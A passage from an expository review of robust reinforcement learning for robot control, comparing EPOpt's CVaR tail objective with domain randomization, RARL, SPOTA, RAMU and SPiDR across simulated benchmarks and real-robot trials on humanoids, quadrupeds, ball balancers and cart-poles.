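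His EPOpt runs followed the original closely, using TRPO, 240 episodes per iteration, and 100 iterations at ε = 1 before switching to ε = 0.1. He trained five policies this way and compared them with others that stayed at ε = 1. After the switch, the average return fell, as one might expect, but the CVaR barely changed. When he then varied the parameters one at a time, the policy switched to ε = 0.1 generally did worse than the one kept at ε = 1.

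Treede first suspected that the ball's random starting position was causing the CVaR to fall, since the worst tenth of the episodes might all have begun in the same awkward part of the plate. He repeated the training with a fixed start. The final return was much higher, but the CVaR still fell as training went on, so he ruled this explanation out.

The difference from the hopper more likely comes from the task, since the base algorithm, batch size and schedule were also the same. At ε = 1, the hopper still fell in more than a quarter of the test cases, and a more careful gait could prevent most of those falls. The ball-on-plate policy trained at ε = 1 already brought the ball to rest close to the centre in most conditions. The ball stopped short mainly when rolling friction was high, and caution worsens that error because the plate has to tilt further to move the ball.

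Treede also tried robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains a second network, the adversary, to disturb the policy. The adversary pushed the ball with a limited force. The policy learned nothing when the limit was 1 newton, and a limit of 0.01 newtons worked best.

EPOpt was better when the ball rolled easily, with low rolling friction or a high centre of mass, and RARL was better when the ball was hard to move. Treede attributes RARL's advantage to its adversary, whose pushes against the ball act like extra friction, so the policy learns to act more forcefully. An engineer choosing between them would need to know in which direction her simulator is likely to be wrong. The comparison is mainly evidence about training on an ensemble, since EPOpt did better at ε = 1, where it has no tail objective.

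### Benchmarks since 2025

Recent studies have mostly tested other ways of emphasising bad cases. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) compared several CVaR methods with PPO on a simulated four-legged robot with random joint gains, random damping and sensor noise. At a CVaR level of 0.25, over ten runs, the two baselines that optimised CVaR directly tended to learn less from successful episodes because they gave high returns little weight. EPOpt could have the same problem.

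Another group of studies tries to avoid simulating episodes that the program will discard. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) trains a separate network to predict which parameter settings will be hard, using results from earlier iterations. Its tests include a simulated lunar lander with varying engine strength and a four-jointed arm with varying damping and maximum torque. One baseline draws 20 settings and trains on the 10 hardest, which corresponds to ε = 0.5, a mild form of tail training. On the hopper, ε = 0.5 did not improve the 10th percentile.

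Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, kept this protocol and improved the predictor. Earlier predictors estimated difficulty for the policy before its latest update, but an update can change which settings are hardest. Their predictor estimates difficulty one step ahead, and they report better tail results for the same amount of simulation. EPOpt avoids outdated estimates by ranking episodes that the current policy has just completed.

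*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) gives low-return simulators more weight without discarding the others. The weights rise exponentially as the return falls, with a limit on how far they can move from the original probabilities. For the fast gait that returns 100 on eight friction values and 40 and 20 on the other two, CVaR at ε = 0.2 gives the last two a weight of one half each and ignores the rest. Weights proportional to exp(−return/20) give 66 per cent to the worst value, 24 per cent to the next and about 1 per cent to each of the others, so the policy still learns a little from the eight values where it does well.

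Kim and Sreenath combine this with an adversary and report better results than other robust methods. They argue that ensemble methods, citing EPOpt, underestimate risk because those methods do not reweight the simulators. This is inaccurate for EPOpt at small ε, which reweights them by discarding the easy episodes.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) put 17 robust methods, including domain randomization and RARL but not EPOpt, into one software library and tested them under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both groups got markedly worse as the disturbances grew. Methods did not reliably do best under the kind of disturbance they were designed for.

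## Does the worst tail reflect ignorance of the physics or bad luck?

The worst tail reflects both. EPOpt's objective ranks parameter settings by expected return, J(π, p), which averages over luck, but its algorithm ranks single episodes, one per sampled setting. A setting can therefore enter the tail because the policy handles it badly or because that one episode happened to go badly.

Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute the variation between runs of the same simulated hopper to its starting conditions. Noise added to the motor torques during training causes further variation. An engineer can turn this noise off on the real robot, so some of the bad luck that shapes the policy need not occur there.

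### How many of the worst episodes come from the worst settings?

Suppose the expected return is normally distributed across settings, with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and each episode adds independent normal noise with standard deviation 20. The worst tenth of any normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations below its mean (the standard normal density at the tenth percentile, 0.1755, divided by 0.1). The tenth of settings with the lowest expected return therefore averages 100 − 17.55, or about 82.5.

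The returns of single episodes have a variance of 10² + 20² = 500 and a standard deviation of 22.4. The worst tenth of episodes averages 100 − 1.755 × 22.4 = 60.8, a shortfall of 39.2. The settings contribute one fifth of the variance (100 of 500), so with normal distributions they also account on average for one fifth of the shortfall, or 7.8 points. The settings behind the worst episodes therefore have an average expected return of about 92.2, and most are fairly ordinary settings that had a bad episode.

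Averaging M episodes per setting divides the noise variance by M. The settings that the program then selects have an average expected return of

100 − 17.55 / √(1 + 4/M).

The 4 is the ratio of the noise variance to the variance between settings, 400/100.

| Episodes per setting | Average expected return of selected settings | Share truly in the worst tenth | Episodes needed for 240 settings | Settings possible with 240 episodes |
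|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.2 | 29% | 240 | 240 |
| 4 | 87.6 | 47% | 960 | 60 |
| 16 | 84.3 | 68% | 3,840 | 15 |

With 16 episodes per setting, the 100 iterations at ε = 0.1 would take 384,000 episodes instead of 24,000. Each update would use 384 episodes instead of 24, which would also make the gradient less noisy. If the budget stays at 240 episodes per iteration, though, the tail consists of one and a half settings, too few to represent the ways the physics can be difficult.

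Financial risk managers have the same problem when they estimate the tail of a portfolio's expected losses, and they call the two-level procedure nested simulation. *Sequential Design and Spatial Modeling for Portfolio Tail Risk Measurement* (2017) gives an example with 1,000 scenarios and 1,000 runs of each, or a million simulations.

Zhu, Liu and Zhou (2015), in *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty*, found that when the total number of runs is fixed, the number of settings should grow as the square of the number of runs per setting. In their test case, the noise was as large as the spread between settings and the tail was the worst 5 per cent. The best split was 824 settings with 13 runs each for a total of about 10,000 runs, and 17,758 settings with 57 runs each for about a million. These numbers are only a rough guide for EPOpt, because they were chosen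 to estimate CVaR accurately and EPOpt needs a gradient.

Zhu and colleagues also point out that extra runs help most for settings near the edge of the tail, where a small error can move a setting in or out. A version of EPOpt could run one or two episodes in every simulator, then use the remaining episodes on those with returns close to the threshold.

### When some settings are noisier than others

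Noise in the returns makes the hard settings difficult to identify, and if some settings are noisier than others, the noisier ones are also over-represented in the worst tail. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 in half of the settings and 30 in the other half, and expected returns have the same distribution in both halves. With one episode per setting, the noisy half supplies about 90 per cent of the worst tenth. The noisy settings in that tenth are easier on average, with a mean expected return of 95.4, compared with 82.9 for the few quiet ones. With 16 episodes per setting, the noisy half's share falls to 61 per cent, still above the 50 per cent that a correct ranking would give.

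Noise also makes the measured CVaR too low. With many episodes per setting, the error that Zhu and colleagues derive is approximately

f(v) · τ² / (2εM),

where f(v) is the probability density of expected returns at the VaR, and τ² is the average noise variance of the settings there. In the example with equal noise and 16 episodes per setting, this comes to 2.2 points, close to the exact figure of 2.1. The noise at easy settings doesn't appear in the formula because, once M is large, it can no longer bring them into the tail.

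The extra attention to noisy settings can help or harm training, depending on where the noise comes from. Suppose a hopper falls in half of its episodes at some friction value, returning 1,300 when it falls and 3,300 when it doesn't, for a standard deviation of 1,000. A small improvement in its gait could prevent many of those falls, so training at that friction value is worthwhile. If the noise instead comes from starting positions that no policy can recover from, the policy learns little from the bad episodes, which replace episodes from difficult physics in the update.

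### Why near-deterministic simulators have less of this problem

A physics engine without added noise produces the same episode every time from the same starting state and actions. If starting states vary little and the random torques are small, a single episode gives a close estimate of J(π, p). In the example with equal noise, reducing the noise's standard deviation from 20 to 5 brings the average for the selected settings to 84.3 with one episode per setting, the same as averaging 16 of the noisier episodes. With a standard deviation of 2, the average is 82.8.

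The hopper trained at ε = 0.1 was probably close to this case by the end of training, since its returns varied little at most settings. A policy that still falls in some episodes has more variable returns, and EPOpt switches to the smaller ε while falls are still common.

An easy precaution is to start every simulator in a batch from the same state, so that a difficult start affects all of them. The ranking then depends more on the physics. The result may be specific to that start, so the program should change the start from batch to batch. This precaution does not help where luck isn't the cause of the worst tail, as in Treede's ball-on-plate task.

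### Should a policy be cautious about luck as well?

EPOpt ranks single episodes, so it in effect optimises a different quantity from its stated objective, the CVaR of the return over physics and luck together. This can change which policy is best. In the example with equal noise, the policy's expected returns average 100, with a standard deviation of 10 across settings, and its episode noise is 20. A steadier policy might average 98 with the same standard deviation across settings, but have episode noise of only 10. The steadier policy is worse by EPOpt's stated objective (80.5 against 82.5) but much better by the CVaR of single episodes (73.2 against 60.8).

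*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) separates caution about the model from caution about luck. Its objective has the same form as EPOpt's but allows other risk measures in place of CVaR. Conventional risk-averse methods assume one known model and apply the risk measure to the random return of an episode. *RASR* (2022) combines the two kinds of caution using the entropic risk measure, −log E[exp(−βG)]/β, where G is the return and a larger β gives more weight to bad results. Applying this measure first to luck and then to the model gives the same answer as applying it to both at once. CVaR lacks this property, so the order matters.

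The choice should depend on how the robot will be used. Over thousands of episodes, luck averages out but a misjudged friction coefficient affects every one, which favours EPOpt's stated objective. If one bad episode can destroy the robot, luck matters too. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) objects that robust methods guard against a wrong model but ignore the risk of a poor outcome in any given run. An engineer with this concern might therefore prefer EPOpt's actual algorithm to its stated objective.

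### One uncertain robot or a thousand different ones

Training is the same whether the parameter distribution describes uncertainty about one robot or real variation between robots, but data can reduce only the uncertainty. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) uses its distribution to account for disturbances and modelling errors that it describes as irreducible.

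Suppose joint friction varies between robots from one factory with a standard deviation of 0.1. An engineer is also unsure of the factory's average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Her distribution for the next robot's friction then has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22. Measuring many robots would establish the average and reduce this to 0.1, but no lower, because the robots differ. Measuring the next robot too would give her its friction almost exactly and help her train a policy for that robot, but a single policy for the whole fleet would still have to work across the spread of 0.1.

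Wear has a similar effect on a single robot. Measuring a joint reduces uncertainty about its current friction, but a policy that has to work for a year must handle every value the friction takes during that year. Rajeswaran and colleagues give wear as one reason to keep updating the distribution with data from the robot.

The worst tenth means something different for a fleet than for a single robot. In a fleet of 1,000, it is about 100 robots, and the manufacturer can decide how much average performance to give up for the sake of their owners. For an engineer with one robot, it is a 10 per cent chance that her robot is among the difficult cases, in which case it will be difficult in every episode. She may do better to measure the friction than to accept a slower gait for the robot's whole life to guard against a value it may not have.

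### Risk over whole episodes or at every step

EPOpt compares the returns of whole episodes, each with fixed parameters. Another approach is to apply a risk measure over possible models at every time step. This suits the many efficient learning algorithms that rely on a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state as the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. These algorithms can learn from single recorded steps.

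When parameters stay fixed for an episode, a Bellman equation over states can fail even for the average return. Benyamine and colleagues show this with a small example, which can be read as a robot that earns 1 per step until it falls. At each step it stays upright with an unknown probability X, uniform between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is ½. If X is fixed for the episode, the average return is 2 log 2, or about 1.39, but putting that value into the Bellman equation gives 1 + ½ × ½ × 1.39 = 1.35. The two values differ because a robot that has stayed up for several steps probably has a high X, so its prospects are better than a new robot's, although both are in the same state. A value that depends only on the state can't account for this.

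They prove that with fixed parameters, only the worst case and the best case satisfy these equations in general. If the parameters change independently at every step, the mean also satisfies them. CVaR doesn't satisfy them in either case. The proof covers risk measures that depend only on the distribution of returns and never rate a better distribution lower. EPOpt can still optimise CVaR because it follows a gradient calculated from whole episodes, but the best policy may need memory of earlier steps, which EPOpt's policy network lacks.

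Queeney and Benosman recover a Bellman equation by building the caution into each step. They call their method RAMU, for risk-averse model uncertainty. Let U(s, a) be the predicted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The update is

U(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · ρ_p { E[ U(s′, a′) | s, a, p ] },

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, p stands for the possible model of the physics, and ρ_p is a risk measure over those models, such as CVaR. The expectation inside the braces averages over luck, so the caution applies only to the physics.

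RAMU doesn't need a simulator with adjustable parameters. It collects data in one training environment and alters the recorded steps:

1. Take a recorded step from s to s′ and make five altered copies. In each copy, multiply the change in every state variable by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2.
2. For each altered next state, calculate the reward plus the discounted predicted return.
3. Sort the five results and take their weighted average, with more weight on the low ones.
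4. Move U(s, a) towards that average.

All five copies start from the same recorded step, so luck in the physics affects them alike and the ranking mostly reflects differences between the models. Queeney and Benosman weighted the five results with the Wang transform, a risk measure that gives them weights of about 46, 23, 15, 10 and 6 per cent, from worst to best. For a normal distribution, it lowers the mean by 0.75 standard deviations, which is as cautious as CVaR at ε = 0.53.

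RAMU met the safety constraint in 80 per cent of cases across five simulated tasks, in environments that differed from the training one, compared with 51 per cent for the same algorithm without altered steps. Altered steps with equal weights met it in 74 per cent, so 23 points of the gain came from varying the physics and 6 from the risk measure. The average reward was also slightly higher with the risk measure than with equal weights. However, in *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), RAMU's policies fell in most trials on a real four-legged robot.

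### How caution at every step adds up

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) describes the benefit of applying CVaR at each step as keeping an agent out of catastrophic states. The drawback is that caution accumulates across steps. If a loss of 5 requires three unlikely events in a row, each with a probability of one tenth, its overall probability is one in a thousand, and the CVaR of the whole outcome at ε = 0.1 is only −0.05. But applying CVaR backwards one step at a time treats the worst tenth as certain at every stage, which gives −5. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) gives a similar case, in which a decision-maker using stepwise CVaR accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5.

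For a robot, the size of the effect depends on how the physics behaves over time. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each contributing 1 to the return on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 due to the physics. There is no discounting or other noise, and ε is 0.1.

| Behaviour of the physics | CVaR of the whole return | Sum of CVaRs at each step |
|---|---|---|
| One setting per episode, equally good or bad at every step | 82.5 | 82.5 |
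| A new independent setting at every step | 98.2 | 82.5 |
| One setting per episode, with opposite effects in the two halves | 100 | 82.5 |

The methods agree when the same setting is bad throughout. When the settings are redrawn at every step, good and bad ones largely cancel out, but the stepwise calculation assumes bad ones at every step. In the last row, low friction might hurt the robot while it accelerates and help it by the same amount later. Every friction value then gives the same total, but the stepwise calculation assumes low friction in the first half and high friction in the second, which no single robot could have.

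RAMU has this weakness because it treats the model as independent across state-action pairs. Queeney and Benosman prove that its objective equals the average return when an adversary can shift the models' probabilities separately at each pair, within limits set by the risk measure.

A milder risk measure at each step can compensate. When the physics changes at every step, the CVaR of the whole return at ε = 0.1 is 98.2, and stepwise CVaR matches it only with an ε of about 0.91. The right stepwise ε depends on the number of steps and on how the physics changes, so an engineer can't simply reuse a value that worked in EPOpt.

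## What did trials on real robots show?

Policies and motion plans optimised over an ensemble have worked on several real robots where ones made for a single simulator failed. EPOpt has run on two laboratory machines, mostly with success. But nobody seems to have published a robot trial comparing EPOpt with the same training at ε = 1. The hardware results therefore support using an ensemble, but they don't show whether the tail objective helps.

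### Ten models of a small humanoid

In *Ensemble-CIO*, Mordatch, Lowrey and Todorov planned movements for the Darwin-OP, a humanoid with 20 motors that weighs just under 3 kg. They computed a target position for every joint at every moment in advance, rather than training a policy, and used the motors' built-in controllers to track these targets. When they planned with a single model, as accurate as they could reasonably make it, the movements were not stable on the robot.

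They then made ten versions of the model by varying the limb masses by 20 per cent, moving the limbs' centres of mass, and shifting the points where the body touches the floor by about 5 mm. No single motion is physically possible for all ten versions, so the program computed one motion for each. It also penalised differences between the motor targets for the ten motions, which pushed the targets towards one set that works for every version. The program minimised the average cost over the ten models plus this penalty, with no extra weight on the worst models.

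The plan came from either the single model or the ensemble, and the robot followed it using its built-in motor control, either alone or with additional feedback. The feedback adjusted the targets whenever the measured joint positions and velocities differed from the plan. Mordatch and colleagues ran 20 trials of each of the four combinations for walking forward, walking sideways and turning by 90 degrees, 240 in total.

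With both the ensemble and the feedback, the robot succeeded in 90 per cent of trials when walking forward, 95 per cent when walking sideways and 80 per cent when turning. These rates cover only the best of the four combinations, which accounted for 60 of the 240 trials. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so the 80 per cent for turning is compatible with a true success rate of about 58 to 92 per cent.

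A trial counted as a success if the robot did not fall, even if it only shuffled on the spot, so Mordatch and colleagues scored progress separately. With the built-in control alone, the robot often stayed upright when following plans from the single model, but it tended to get stuck. Adding the extra feedback made these plans perform worse and the ensemble plans perform better. Mordatch and colleagues suspect that with a single wrong model, the plan and the feedback shared the same errors, which then built up. The high success rates were therefore due to the ensemble and the extra feedback together.

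With the ensemble plans, the robot moved visibly more carefully. It put its feet down flat instead of landing on the heel, lifted them higher, and took more and smaller steps. Minimizing the average cost over ten models was enough to produce this caution, presumably because a motion that fails in even one or two of them raises that average a lot. Cautious movement therefore doesn't show that a robot was trained on a tail objective such as CVaR.

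The design has some weaknesses. The 20 trials of each combination ran one after another, so wear or a warm motor could have affected some combinations more than others, and an experimenter judged the outcomes by eye. The robot also got up from the floor using the ensemble plans, but its control board failed before anyone could count the successes.

### A cylinder with the wrong mass

In *Reinforcement learning for non-prehensile manipulation*, Lowrey, Kolev and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the ensemble by changing a single parameter. They used three small robot arms as fingers to push a 0.34 kg cylinder so that it followed a moving target. They trained the policy, a linear function from 36 measurements to 9 motor torques, in simulation to maximize average reward.

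They compared three policies. One trained with the correct mass and one with a wrong mass of 0.40 kg. The third trained on an ensemble of masses drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.40 kg and standard deviation of 0.03 kg. In the test, the target spiralled out to 4 cm from the centre and then made a full circle, all within 4 seconds. Each policy ran ten times in a simulator with the correct mass and ten times on the robots. The table gives the average distance between cylinder and target.

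| Mass in training | Simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 kg (correct) | 2.10 cm | 2.33 cm |
| 0.40 kg (wrong) | 2.65 cm | 3.40 cm |
| Ensemble around 0.40 kg | 2.15 cm | 2.52 cm |

On the robots, training with the wrong mass increased the error by 1.07 cm, and training with the ensemble removed 0.88 cm of that increase, or about four fifths. A cylinder that stayed at the centre would be at most 4 cm from the target, so the policy trained with the wrong mass hardly followed the target. The true mass is two standard deviations below the ensemble's mean, so only about 2 per cent of training episodes used a cylinder that light, but training on nearby masses still helped.

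The policy trained on the single correct model still did best, so measuring the mass helped more than training across a range of masses. For all three policies, Lowrey and colleagues also randomly shifted the bases of the arms in every training episode, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the spread in mass, but it includes no policy trained on a completely fixed simulator. They published averages without the variation between runs, and the ten runs repeat a single policy, so the figures do not show how much the results would have differed after a second training run.

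Rajeswaran, the first author of EPOpt, also co-wrote the paper on this trial, but the trial used the average objective, and the paper mentions EPOpt only as a way to improve the model later. The tail objective could have helped or harmed here, depending on which cylinders are harder to steer. If heavy cylinders are harder, the worst tenth of this ensemble would consist mostly of cylinders above about 0.44 kg, even further from the real one. If light cylinders are harder, because they slide away from the fingers, the worst tenth would be close to the real one.

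*Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) supports the same conclusion about ensembles on two other machines, a Furuta pendulum, which hangs from a rotating arm, and an arm that swings a ball on a string into a cup. Policies trained without randomization solved both tasks in the simulator but failed on the hardware. Policies trained with a fixed uniform distribution over the parameters did better, but their returns varied a lot and they sometimes failed unexpectedly. A tail objective is meant to prevent such failures, provided that they also occur somewhere in the ensemble.

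### SPOTA's stopping rule

These trials don't show how many simulators are enough. In 2019, Muratore and colleagues addressed this question with SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment), which keeps adding simulators until an estimate of the remaining loss is small. The estimate is based on the simulation optimization bias, the amount by which a policy's score on the simulators used to select it exceeds the highest average score any policy can achieve.

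Suppose a floor is equally likely to be rough or slippery. One policy returns 100 on rough floors and 60 on slippery ones, and another returns 60 and 100. Both average 80. An engineer who draws one floor and picks the better policy for it always sees a score of 100, which is 20 above the policy's true average, so the bias is 20. If she draws two floors, half the time they differ and she sees 80, and half the time they match and she sees 100. Her average score is then 90, and the bias is 10. With four floors, the bias is 7.5.

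She cannot calculate the bias for a real task, because she would need the best possible policy over infinitely many simulators. SPOTA uses a related quantity called the optimality gap, the difference in average return between the best possible policy and the candidate that training has produced. With J(π) for the average of J(π, p) over the parameter distribution, the gap of a candidate c is

G(c) = max over π of J(π) − J(c).

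The corresponding estimate from n sampled simulators is

Ĝ_n(c) = max over π of Ĵ_n(π) − Ĵ_n(c).

If the candidate has not trained on these n simulators, the average of Ĵ_n(c) is J(c), so that term cancels when we subtract the true gap from the average estimated gap, leaving the simulation optimization bias. Since this bias is never negative, the estimated gap is on average too high, which is the safe direction for a stopping rule. In the example with two floors, the first policy has a true gap of zero because no policy averages more than 80. Its estimated gap from one floor is 0 if the floor is rough and 40 if it is slippery, for an average of 20, which equals the bias.

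Each round of SPOTA has four steps:

1. Train a candidate policy on a set of sampled simulators, five in the first round.
2. Train 20 reference policies, each starting from the candidate and each on its own new simulators.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy on the reference policy's simulators, and record how much better the reference policy does.
4. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the average difference. Stop if it is below a chosen threshold, and otherwise start again with more simulators.

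In step 3, both policies get the same starting positions and sensor noise, so luck affects them alike. If a reference policy does worse than the candidate, the program looks for another that does better on that simulator and counts the difference as zero if it finds none.

In step 4, the program resamples the recorded differences 1,000 times and calculates the mean of each resample. The limit is twice the original mean minus the 5th percentile of these means. If the mean difference is 40 and the 5th percentile is 34, the limit is 46. The threshold was 50 for the first of the two robots, where a perfect episode scores 2,000 points before discounting.

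SPOTA needs a lot of simulation. With Muratore and colleagues' settings, only a fifth of the simulated data is used for the candidate policy, and the rest is used for reference policies that never run on a robot. The gap calculation also assumes that each reference policy is the best possible for its simulators, but reinforcement learning finds only locally good ones. If the reference policies barely improve on the candidate they start from, the estimated gap is small and training stops too early. SPOTA's guarantee is about average return, so a policy can pass the test and still do badly on a few simulators.

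### EPOpt on a ball balancer and a cart-pole

Muratore and colleagues compared SPOTA on hardware with two other methods, EPOpt and plain PPO. They ran EPOpt at ε = 0.2, using PPO for the updates. They trained plain PPO on a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values.

The ball balancer tilts a plate with two motors to bring a ball to the centre. Each policy had 40 runs of 4 seconds, five from each of eight starting positions. The cart-pole drives a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright. A separate controller first swung the pole up, and each policy then had ten runs of 8 seconds.

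PPO trained on a single simulator failed in all but 2 trials on the ball balancer and in every trial on the cart-pole, although it had solved both tasks in simulation. SPOTA and EPOpt succeeded in most cases. Muratore and colleagues plotted the hardware returns but gave no table of values. They compare randomized training with training on one simulator, but do not say whether SPOTA or EPOpt performed better.

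Any difference between SPOTA and EPOpt would be hard to interpret. SPOTA maximises the average return while EPOpt maximises the CVaR, but SPOTA also chooses simulators differently and has its own stopping rule. The trial did not include EPOpt at ε = 1, which would have isolated the effect of the tail objective.

In simulation, EPOpt got a lower return near the manufacturer's values but did better in difficult conditions such as low friction, as Muratore and colleagues expected from the CVaR objective. Whether this trade-off helps on the real robot depends on how difficult its conditions are. Their ensemble for the ball balancer varied 21 parameters, including gravity, which had a standard deviation of 20 per cent. Gravity in a laboratory is known very precisely, so the worst fifth of simulations, which EPOpt trains on, may have included some with unrealistic gravity.

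Treede had found in simulation that switching to ε = 0.1 made his ball-on-plate policy worse. The hardware result is consistent with this, because a policy can centre a ball without being the best available.

All the policies lost more performance on the cart-pole than on the ball balancer. Muratore and colleagues suspect the cause was effects missing from the simulator, such as heavy wear on the plastic pinion that drives the cart along its rail. Returns also varied more on the cart-pole. The researchers attribute much of this to the swing-up controller, which left the pole in a different state each time the policy took over.

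### A safety limit on a race car and a four-legged robot

A robot can earn a high return and still act dangerously, so As and colleagues treated reward and safety separately. Their ordinary domain randomization maximises the average return over the ensemble while keeping the average safety cost over the same ensemble below a set limit.

The trials used a remote-controlled race car and the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The Go1 had to follow speed and direction commands, with a penalty of 1 whenever a joint was in the outermost quarter of its range, where the legs can hit each other. Each method had five separate training runs, and each resulting policy made five trials on the car or ten on the Go1. All policies on the Go1 received the same sequence of commands.

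Ordinary domain randomization stayed within the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both robots, the Go1 and the race car. SPiDR, which adds a penalty where the simulators predict different next states, stayed within the budget on both. The penalty did not reduce its performance. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and robot, and on the race car SPiDR earned more reward because the other policies often overshot the goal. When they repeated the Go1 experiment with PPO as the learning algorithm, As and colleagues again found that only SPiDR stayed within the budget.

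The average cost in simulation can be too low for two reasons. First, averaging can hide a high cost in a few simulators. Suppose the budget is 10, and a policy has a cost of 5 in nine simulators and 50 in the tenth. The average is 9.5, so the policy passes, but on a robot that resembles the tenth simulator it would cost five times the budget. A CVaR constraint at ε = 0.1 would reject this policy. Second, every simulator in the ensemble may be wrong in the same way, and then even a CVaR constraint can pass an unsafe policy. The hardware results do not show which of the two caused the violations.

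The SPiDR trials are still the closest thing to a hardware comparison between an average and a more pessimistic objective, because SPiDR only adds a penalty to ordinary domain randomization. Unlike CVaR, however, the penalty applies to individual actions and only to the safety cost.

On the Go1, As and colleagues also ran RAMU, Queeney and Benosman's method of applying a risk measure at every step. With its default settings, RAMU followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8 per cent of trials and fell in the rest. SPiDR completed every trial without a fall.

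As and colleagues, who ran this comparison, developed the rival method SPiDR, and the conditions were not equal. RAMU trained in a single simulator and altered the recorded steps, while SPiDR trained on an ensemble. As and colleagues think the missing ensemble is the main reason for the falls. They note that RAMU could be combined with domain randomization, but they left it out because RAMU's official implementation does not include it. They also adjusted SPiDR to the robot to some extent, starting with a large penalty and lowering it in trials on the robot until the safety cost was close to the budget. RAMU had no such adjustment. The result is good evidence that RAMU's altered steps cannot replace an ensemble of simulators on this robot, but it is little help in judging what a risk measure would add to an ensemble.

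### Has anyone changed only the level of risk?

Several groups have trained four-legged robots with an adjustable level of caution, but none of these trials isolates the effect of ε as EPOpt uses it.

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* comes closest to testing this method on a real robot. Policies were trained at several CVaR levels, and a multi-armed bandit selected among them as a Unitree Go2 robot walked. A multi-armed bandit is an algorithm that tries several options and increasingly selects those with the best results so far. It needed only the return of each episode, with no measurements of the ground or the robot's physics. On terrain not used in training, the bandit settled on the best policy within two minutes of walking.

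Using a bandit is a useful way to avoid choosing ε in advance. This differs from fixing two levels and measuring both, because a bandit quickly stops using the policies that do badly and so collects little data about them. It also needs time on the robot, and a very poor policy could damage the machine before the bandit drops it.

*Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a single network that takes the desired level of caution as an input. During training, the program draws this level at random along with the walking command, so an operator can change it later without retraining. In trials with a real four-legged ANYmal robot on an obstacle course, a cautious setting made the robot safer on stairs but kept it from climbing a dangerous obstacle or stepping into a deep pit. With a risk-seeking setting, the robot walked faster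 up a slope and got over the obstacle, so neither setting was best for the whole course.

Here the risk level can change while everything else stays the same, which a test of ε would need. But the program applies the risk measure to the whole distribution of returns that it learns to predict from each state. It does not rank simulators by how well the policy does in them.

*Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) does the same with CVaR. Let Z(s) be the predicted distribution of the return from state s. The policy then favours actions for which

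r + γ · CVaR_ε(Z(s′)) − CVaR_ε(Z(s))

is high, where r is the reward and s′ the next state. The method is aimed at sudden changes in terrain, pushes and uncertain loads, and domain randomization comes in separately to help the policy transfer. If the network that predicts the returns is not told the simulator's parameters, the tail of Z mixes bad luck with difficult physics, so a success on the robot would be evidence for caution in general and not for training on the hardest physics.

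A direct test would train EPOpt at ε = 1 and at ε = 0.1 with the same simulators and the same amount of data in each update, repeat the training several times, and alternate the policies on the robot. If the real fall rates were 25 and 10 per cent, a difference similar to that between the two simulated hopper policies, the test would need about 100 runs of each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. The largest trial on the ball balancer or the humanoid had 40 runs per policy.

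A test of CVaR on real hardware would also need more than one kind of robot. A single robot is one point in the parameter distribution, and if that point lies near the middle, the tail objective should do worse, as it did at the median in the hopper simulations. An experimenter would have to create difficult settings, for instance by strapping weights to the robot or changing the floor, and report the results for each. Testing only the unmodified robot will probably show the performance lost to caution but not the benefit in difficult settings.

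### The objectives in recent hardware work

Most of these hardware projects from 2025 and 2026 still maximise an average and add any caution in some other way. For example, As and colleagues maximise the average return with a penalised safety limit. The Unitree Go2 policies are the exception because they were trained with a CVaR constraint.

Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, also used a cart-pole. They trained one policy to swing the pole up and another to balance it, both to maximise the expected return. For the swing-up, they drew parameters uniformly from intervals around the measured values and gradually widened the intervals during training.

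They trained their balancing policy without an ensemble, using a single, carefully built model of their own machine. In five recorded experiments, the policy steadied the pole after taps that moved it by up to about 14 degrees. Muratore and colleagues' single-simulator policy had failed every trial on a cart-pole. The two studies used different machines, learning algorithms and starting conditions, so the better model may not explain the different results, but a single simulator is sometimes enough.

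The swing-up was harder. The first policy, again trained on one model, worked in simulation but broke the cart's plastic wheel in about two seconds on the real robot. It had learned to switch the motor between −10 and +10 volts in less than a twentieth of a second, which made the wheel slip and then break. Xu and Tran then smoothed the voltage with a filter, randomized the parameters that mattered most and added the gradual schedule. In all their experiments, the new policy swung the pole high enough for the balancing policy to take over. The ensemble explains only part of this improvement, because the filter directly prevents the rapid switching that broke the wheel.

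In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) tested domain randomization outdoors on a catamaran of about 36 kg that collects floating waste. The boat's mass and drag change as its net fills, and wind and currents disturb its motion. The researchers randomized the observations, the actions and the boat's dynamics in training. Before testing the policy on the water, they ran it in a second simulator with independently written physics to check that it had not merely adapted to the peculiarities of the first.

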